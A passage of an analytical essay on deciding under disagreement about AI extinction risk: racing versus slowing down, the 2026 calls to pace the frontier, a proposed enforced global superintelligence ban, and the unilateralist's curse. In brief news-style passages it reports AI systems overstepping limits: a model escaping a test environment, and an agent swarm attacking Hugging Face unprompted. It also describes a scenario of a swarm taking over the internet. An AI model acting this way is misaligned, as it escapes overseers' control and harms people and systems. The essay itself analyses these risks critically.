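At a risk of 5 percent, racing scores 0.95 and letting the rival win scores 0.69. At 50 percent, the scores are 0.50 and 0.56, so the company should give way. More generally, if the rival's victory is worth *v* and carries a fraction *c* of the risk, the threshold credence is

*p** = (1 − *v*)/(1 − *vc*),

which is about 42 percent here. The table shows how far it moves.

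| Value if the rival wins | Rival carries 10 percent of the risk | 40 percent | 70 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 percent | 16 percent | 27 percent | 53 percent |
| 0.7 | 32 percent | 42 percent | 59 percent | 81 percent |
| 0.5 | 53 percent | 63 percent | 77 percent | 91 percent |

A company that puts the risk at 5 percent should race in all twelve cases, but one that puts it at 50 percent should give way in five of them. Its leaders need to decide how much to defer only in those five. When the rival's risk is 40 percent of the company's, the two estimates lead to different decisions if a safe victory for the rival is worth between about 0.63 and 0.97 times as much as a safe victory for the company.

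In the original example, giving way when the risk is really 5 percent loses 0.26, while racing when it is really 50 percent loses only 0.06. Leaders who can't decide between the two estimates should therefore race unless they give the higher one a weight of at least 81 percent.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, provides some support for a figure like 40 percent. He estimates the chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50 percent if companies did only as much safety work as normal business incentives encourage, and at 20 percent, or 40 percent of the first figure, with their current level of effort. He also thinks a really good alignment team with years to work would lower the overall risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one. Taking 20 points off a 50 percent risk leaves 60 percent of it,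 and racing would then win narrowly, by 0.50 to 0.49.

The example measures what is good for the world, but leaders may also want to win for their own sake. Karnofsky suspects that some developers would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. If a leader values a rival's victory at only 0.1, the threshold rises to 94 percent. Such a person would keep racing at either credence, so a chief executive who gives a high estimate won't necessarily stop.

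### If your own company is the careful one

Most leaders would probably object that their own company is more careful than its rival. If the rival is more dangerous and its victory is worth less, racing scores higher at every level of risk, unless the race itself makes AI more dangerous. Coxon's complaint about competitive pressure suggests that racing does increase the danger.

Suppose a careless company will build superintelligence at a risk *p* if nobody competes with it. A careful company could enter the race with an even chance of winning, and its superintelligence would carry only 40 percent of that risk. Entering lowers the average risk to 0.7*p* if competition doesn't make either company more reckless. If competition raises the risk from both by more than 43 percent, entering does more harm than good. If the careful company has only a one-in-five chance of winning, that threshold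 falls to 14 percent, and neither threshold depends on *p*.

People who disagree about Anthropic therefore need to compare how careful it is with how much it speeds up everyone else. Karnofsky expects it to balance safety and commercial success better than other companies, and advises people to judge a company by its whole record of decisions instead of one promise. Some of that record is not reassuring. According to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment in February 2026, and a version of one of its models escaped a controlled test environment in April.

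The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky argued in an earlier post that, if there were strong evidence that alignment was very hard and would require heroic coordination, people concerned about AI should spread the warning and press for cooperation. If there were strong evidence that it wasn't, they could put more effort into speeding up the countries, companies and people most likely to use AI wisely. In the racing example, if alignment is so hard that even a careful company would probably fail, *c* is close to 1 and it hardly matters who wins, so slowing everyone down is more useful than putting a careful company in front. If careful work is usually enough, who wins matters much more.

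A commenter who works on setting priorities replied to the writer who thought the exact figure between 1 and 99 percent hardly mattered. The commenter would rather have a credible estimate of the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it, partly because the estimate would help settle whether racing is a good idea. The writer answered that, in a perfect world, even a 1 percent risk would make companies very cautious. It should, but it wouldn't usually make them stop. If a company's own risk is 1 percent and its rival's is 0.4 percent, giving way is better only if the rival's victory is worth more than 99.4 percent as much as the company's own.

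### Who would rather slow down together

Karnofsky rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slowed down but would lose out by slowing down alone. He thinks too many developers want to go fast. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the developers think AI is.

In this example, two companies are equally likely to win if they move at the same pace. Each values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.7. If both slow down, the delay reduces the value by 5 percent, but safety work lowers the risk to 60 percent of its original level. If only one slows down, the other wins and the risk falls only to 95 percent of its original level. The table shows how one company would score each outcome.

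| Risk if both race | Both race | Both slow down | It slows down alone | Only its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 20 percent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 50 percent | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

At 5 percent, the company would rather race even if its rival offered to slow down, as Karnofsky says. At 20 percent, it prefers a joint slowdown to a race but would do even better by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs enforcement. At 50 percent, it would keep the agreement voluntarily if it trusted its rival to keep it too. With these invented numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for companies that put the risk between about 12 and 41 percent. Amodei's and Musk's published estimates are mostly in that range.

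Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be secretly hoping for a slowdown. He added that he would be very surprised if that were true of Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China, but Musk publicly supported a slowdown within the next 14 months.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories' seniority is a reason to doubt Karnofsky's prediction that progress would slow only slightly if everyone concerned about AI risk withdrew, though many of them may want less caution than he does.

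OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his researchers had helped shape the statement. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he had also talked to the White House about keeping the option to slow down. But on the day of the statement, Zuckerberg presented widely available superintelligence as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

People can support building a way to slow AI development without wanting to use it yet. In the two-company example, a leader who puts the risk at 5 percent would lose about 2 percent of the value of the future by agreeing to slow down now. Suppose the leader also sees an 8 percent chance that new evidence will raise the estimate to 50 percent, and otherwise expects it to fall to about 1 percent. If the evidence comes in time, being able to slow down is worth 8 percent of the gain from doing so when the estimate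 is 50 percent. That is about 1.1 percent of the value of the future, and the leader should be willing to give up about that much to have the option.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The other is his alarm at the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

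Neither reason requires a high estimate of extinction risk. A person who puts that risk at 5 percent or lower could support a slowdown solely to prevent the economic damage.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do whether or not other companies follow. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei had earlier argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down, and he still thinks verification would be very hard.

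He also says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Karnofsky likewise thinks extra time is worth more than it used to be. So a person could oppose a slowdown in 2023 and support one in 2026 without changing their estimate of the risk.

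The response was quick. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and takes its headline from Musk's reply. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed that day.

This is a poor test of whether people with very different estimates can support the same policy, because Amodei's and Musk's estimates are close together. Support may also reflect commercial interests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. If a slowdown in the two-company example raised one company's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, that company should support it at any risk above 4 percent, rather than above 12 percent. Outsiders could then infer much less from its support about how dangerous its leaders thought AI was.

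### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which limits agreements that reduce competition. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic discussed a possible coordinated and verified pause. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

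Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to develop AI more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated largely on September 12, through the essay and the public replies to it, but that the coordination began to take shape with the July statement.

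The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole competitive disadvantage, which is why the employees who signed the July statement asked for government help. In the two-company example, slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a company at all three levels of risk.

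Government help may be hard to get. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

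Fear of catastrophe doesn't reliably predict which side people take. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill us all if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine how safe it is. He and Amodei both warn of disaster, but disagree about whether competing companies can be trusted to prevent it together. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he thinks agents with hacking tools, few safeguards and days to work unsupervised could do enormous harm, so he wants companies to stop racing to build them.

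## Backing an enforced global ban, and acting alone

Companies can refuse to join a voluntary slowdown, and a country can restrain only its own companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere and, as a last resort, to use force against anyone who defies the ban. Few responses to AI risk would require greater sacrifices, so someone torn between risk estimates of 5 and 50 percent can't assume that both lead to the same decision. A high estimate may also tempt some people to take drastic steps alone, whatever everyone else thinks.

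### What the ban would involve

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they are close to certain of this. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review by Kraus (2025), begins with an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem.

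Four researchers at Soares's institute worked out a detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The book sets this limit at eight chips. People could keep using existing AI models.

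Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough for long, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. So the coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The ban might last decades.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, describes how the ban would be enforced. A council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could order an inspection by majority vote, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Sanctions would normally come before force. If they failed, and there was credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, a member state could take military action against the equipment. A country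 could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its chips first and could still face force afterwards.

Yudkowsky says in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that enforcement could mean a conventional airstrike on a data centre, even in a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea. He doesn't expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, but thinks the risk would be worth taking. He wants governments to make the threat very clear in advance, because wars often start when one country fails to foresee how another will react. The threat also has to be believable. A president who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent may be unwilling to risk nuclear war over one data centre, and a rival who knows this has less reason to comply.

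### Reviewers who support less

Several reviewers agree that superintelligence could kill everyone but are less sure that it would. Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, would add only the word "probably" to the claim that everyone dies. Another reviewer put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent.

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a middle position in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He considers a takeover risk of 1 to 40 percent high but not extremely high, and his own estimate is at the lower end. He favours many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He worries that people who hear only about a ban will decide that it can't happen and give up. He once tried to persuade a potential donor to start giving, someone rich enough to double philanthropic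 spending on AI safety. The person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and dismissed the idea as unrealistic.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, disagrees with the book about the probability of a takeover and how to reduce it. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), he argues that the path from today's AI to superintelligence offers many chances to lower the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, traces the proposed ban to the belief that a single AI will improve itself so fast that nobody can study its weaker predecessors first. If progress is more gradual, researchers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but she wasn't convinced.

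These disagreements are about how large the risk is and how much of it less drastic measures would remove. MacAskill said he knew nobody who put the risk at 10 percent and thought that only a global moratorium could reduce it. The two views are consistent but rarely held together, probably because people who think nothing else will work tend to put the risk much higher.

### A prohibition that 50,000 people could sign

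In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a much shorter demand. The full text, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and most of the public clearly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a signatory.

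Signatories did not have to give a probability. Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher who signed, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. Both figures are far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. The institute also mentioned threats to national security, so a person could sign without thinking extinction at all likely.

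The statement was easier to support partly because it left out enforcement. Someone who wants the prohibition might still oppose using force or restricting research to enforce it, so the number of signatures on the statement doesn't show how many people would back the treaty.

### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a ban sacrifices a tenth of everything at stake and removes half the risk. The threshold credence, above which the ban does more good than harm, is 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the ban saves 2.5 percent of what is at stake, less than the 10 percent it sacrifices. At a risk of 50 percent, it saves 25 percent. Someone who can't choose between the two estimates should back the ban if they give the higher one a weight of more than one third.

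This calculation counts the full burden even if a catastrophe happens anyway. If the burden falls only on survivors, as the loss of later medical progress would, the threshold drops slightly, to 18 percent.

Whether a ban would realistically lose a tenth of the good that superintelligence could do depends on whose lives count. People alive now could easily lose more than that from decades without better medicine. On the impersonal view, the models of when to launch superintelligence show that delay alone loses far less. But a one-in-ten chance that the ban becomes permanent, and loses nearly all of that good, would bring the expected loss back to about a tenth.

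*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments, since they already guard against much smaller risks from nuclear power and other industries. That comparison supports strict precautions, but nuclear safety rules require giving up far less than a tenth of everything at stake. If the risk is 10 percent, a ban that halves it is worth having only if it means giving up less than 5 percent of what is at stake.

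### If enforcement goes wrong

The ban might collapse, provoke a war or help a government keep power permanently. The table starts with the same ban and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The losses are shares of everything at stake.

| Assumption | Total cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban works as planned | 10 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |
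| It has an even chance of collapsing and achieving nothing | 10 percent | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| It has an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse raises the risk by a fifth | 10 percent | 15 percent | 67 percent |
| It adds a 2 percent chance of a war that destroys half of what is at stake | 11 percent | 50 percent | 22 percent |
| It adds a 10 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship that wastes half of what is at stake | 15 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
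| It lowers the chance of such a dictatorship by 10 points | 5 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| It may collapse and achieve nothing, and adds both the war and dictatorship risks | 16 percent | 25 percent | 64 percent |

A person at 5 percent should oppose the ban in all seven rows. A person at 50 percent should support it in five of them, and oppose it where a collapse makes AI more dangerous or where all three problems occur together.

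The ban's collapse could raise the risk if cautious countries had obeyed it while a secret project carried on. The four researchers accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of abandoning the ban and building superintelligence themselves. They think their plan would work if governments adopted it soon, but would work less well once chips have spread further or new methods need fewer of them.

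They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that racing is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence that obeys them. If they are right, the ban reduces the danger of dictatorship and the threshold falls. But this argument applies only if companies can make superintelligence obey somebody, and Yudkowsky and Soares think companies can't.

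A higher estimate of the risk from AI also justifies accepting a greater risk of war. If the estimate is 25 percent, the ban in the first row stops being worthwhile once it adds more than a 5 percent chance of a war that destroys half of what is at stake. If the estimate is 50 percent, that limit rises to 30 percent. Two governments with these different estimates could therefore both support the treaty but disagree strongly about enforcing it.

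### What cheaper measures would leave

The 20 percent threshold comes from comparing the ban with doing nothing. MacAskill and Shlegeris would compare it with the many less burdensome measures they favour. Suppose those measures remove 40 percent of the risk, and the ban would then remove half of what remains. The ban would then remove 30 percent of the original risk instead of 50, which raises its threshold to 33 percent. If the other measures remove 80 percent of the risk, the ban isn't worthwhile at any credence below 100 percent.

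One reader told MacAskill that his "easier wins" were unlikely to bring the risk below 50 percent. For someone who agrees, these measures hardly affect the threshold. Finding out how well they work could therefore help settle the argument over a ban as much as deciding whose estimate of the total risk to trust.

### How much risk is unacceptable

A small online poll of people interested in effective altruism asked for the lowest probability of doom at which it would be unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1 percent. The person who ran the poll answered 80 percent, partly out of fear that a pause would become permanent, and partly because even an AI that took control might end poverty and disease. (He or she wanted to pause after reaching AGI, before superintelligence.)

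At most seven people answered this question, so the median is almost no evidence of what the public thinks. The range of answers is more informative. Anyone who accepts the 1 percent limit should oppose building AGI whether they put the risk at 5 or 50 percent, and anyone who accepts the 80 percent limit should allow it in either case. How much these people defer hardly matters, because they disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

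About four fifths of the people who answered another question in the poll didn't count a loss of human control as doom. Someone who counts only deaths as doom may accept a higher risk of losing control than a "doom" figure suggests.

One reader rejected the whole exercise, arguing that a risk of extinction means expected deaths, and that nobody may decide alone to gamble with everyone's lives, whether the expected toll is a million or a billion. The pollster asked about the billions who might die without AGI, and whether a United Nations vote would make the gamble acceptable. A vote wouldn't make AGI safer, but it would answer the objection that one person or company had decided for everyone.

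### When anyone can act alone

A treaty needs many governments to agree. Other drastic steps need only one willing person, company or country, which creates a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each take an action that would do harm, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging that it would do good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody acts is

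1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65 percent.

With 20 people, it is 88 percent. The group acts too often because the person with the most favourable opinion decides for all of them, though nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless.

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's case is closer to the choices people face over AI. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make a devastating bomb, and at first he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb, so he told colleagues and helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

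The curse also applies to building superintelligence. If ten companies could each launch it, the company with the lowest estimate of the risk is likely to go first, even if the other nine think it far too dangerous. This is a good argument for letting governments decide together, even if nobody believes that doom is nearly certain.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, enough to cancel out the group's tendency to act too often. The simplest method is to share evidence and arguments first, which may be enough if the disagreement comes from a fact that only some of them know. But people who could act may not know about each other, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

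A person who can't consult the others can still take their probable views into account. If anyone else also favours the action, it will happen anyway, so one person's choice matters only when all the others are against it. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person independently judges it correctly nine times out of ten. If one person is in favour and two are against, the odds are 9 to 1 that the action is bad. If one is in favour and nine are against, the odds are about 43 million to 1. Real people share information and make the same mistakes, so the true odds would be much less extreme.

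Bostrom and colleagues do a similar calculation for actions whose value can vary. When the true value and each person's error both typically vary by about 1 unit, each of two people should act only if the benefit seems greater than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

They doubt that most people could do such calculations reliably, so they also suggest letting the group decide. People can keep their own opinions but follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In the example with ten people, requiring a majority lowers the chance of a harmful action from 65 percent to about 1 in 7,000. Even requiring a second person to agree lowers it to 26 percent. In 1974, American biologists stopped research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers together, and agreed on guidelines the next year.

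Voting helps much less when people make the same mistake for the same reason. If all ten rely on the same argument, so that they are always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful action is 10 percent with or without a vote.

Who votes also matters. People who think an action is a bad idea may never acquire the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act may be biased towards action. A vote limited to companies capable of building superintelligence would have this bias, and would leave out nearly everyone the result affects.

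Another objection is that many reformers and scientists in history did good by defying the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and also that the rule might have required Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independence so strongly that some extra defiance helped. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also said that the rule could help groups that are already too powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose members would otherwise break ranks.

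The draft treaty reduces the unilateralist's curse among companies, since none could decide for itself to build superintelligence, but leaves it among member states. Any member state that finds credible evidence of a violation may use force, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. If ten countries were willing to act and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly seeing a threat, the chance of an unjustified attack would again be 65 percent. Requiring the council's approval first would lower that chance but slow the response to a real emergency.

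### When anyone can block a good action

The same arithmetic works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If ten governments must all accept a ban that would do good, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting it, the ban has a 65 percent chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto of each permanent member of the UN Security Council. The government most pessimistic about the ban has too much influence, so a government with a veto should be reluctant to use it when nearly everyone else approves.

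The draft treaty lets a majority of the council order inspections and adjust the technical limits, but any single member can block an amendment to the main text. That protects the ban from being weakened hastily and also makes a badly written ban hard to fix.

Deferring to the majority can therefore also mean doing more. A government that privately puts the risk at 5 percent could have good reason not to veto a treaty if nine equally well-informed governments put it at 50 percent.

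### Why deference matters most here

Someone who overestimates AI risk and chooses a safety career mostly wastes their own time. A donor who makes the same mistake wastes money that could have helped people elsewhere, but other donors can partly make up for it. Someone who takes drastic action alone can cause harm that is certain and irreversible to people who never agreed to it, for a benefit that may never come.

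Other people's opinions also matter more when one person can act alone. Suppose ten equally competent people can each take an action that is worth taking only if the risk is above 20 percent. Nine put the risk at 5 percent and one at 50. If each follows their personal credence, the tenth person acts for everyone. If they average their credences, all ten arrive at 9.5 percent and nobody acts. If six had put the risk at 50 percent and four at 5, the average would have been 32 percent and all ten would have supported the action.

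The earlier argument for acting on personal credences was that it spreads a community's efforts. That argument is reasonable for research and donations, where many people can each pursue a different idea, but it doesn't support an action that one person can force on everyone else.

Actions that are easy to reverse and mostly affect the person taking them need much less deference. Coxon could resign from Anthropic and publish his reasons without first persuading most of his colleagues.

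### Limits that hold at any estimate

No estimate of AI risk justifies violence by an individual or a private group. The people it would hurt have a right not to be harmed, whatever anyone else forecasts. Anyone who claims an exception because they feel certain would have to grant it to everyone who feels equally certain about a different disaster, and many of those people would be wrong.

Yudkowsky makes a related distinction between lawful and unlawful force. People can learn a fair law and avoid punishment by obeying it, but they can't predict what a stranger will decide to punish. He accepts that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it. A government enforcing a bad treaty could therefore do terrible harm, and lawful authority doesn't by itself make force right. The draft treaty requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and forbids countries from using it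 to take territory or replace governments.

He also argues that private violence couldn't prevent a catastrophe, because other researchers and companies would carry on. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis. In terms of the threshold rule, the share of risk removed is zero, so no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the violence. This is a useful answer to people who say that anyone who really feared extinction would turn violent. But it depends on the prediction that violence wouldn't work, and the moral objection to violence would stand even if that prediction were wrong.

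In *You can't trust violence*, a campaigner who denounced an attack on Altman expects violence to discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder. The campaigner cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan finding that nonviolent movements generally did better than violent ones. That research covered campaigns for independence or regime change, so it is less direct evidence about a campaign for a single policy.

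According to the same post, the protest group Stop AI has had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start that covers property as well as people, and another group, PauseAI, rejects all illegal activity. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, says that neither he nor the movement's leaders call for lawless violence, but he accepts state force as a last resort against someone who flagrantly breaks an established treaty.

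These policies can't guarantee how every supporter will behave. The campaigner once warned AI companies about a former leader of Stop AI who had disappeared after suggesting that he might turn violent. The post also calls the unacceptable danger from AI "simply a fact", not a radical ideology. A reader objected that dangerous movements also regard their core beliefs as facts, so being sure of the danger is no safeguard against violence.
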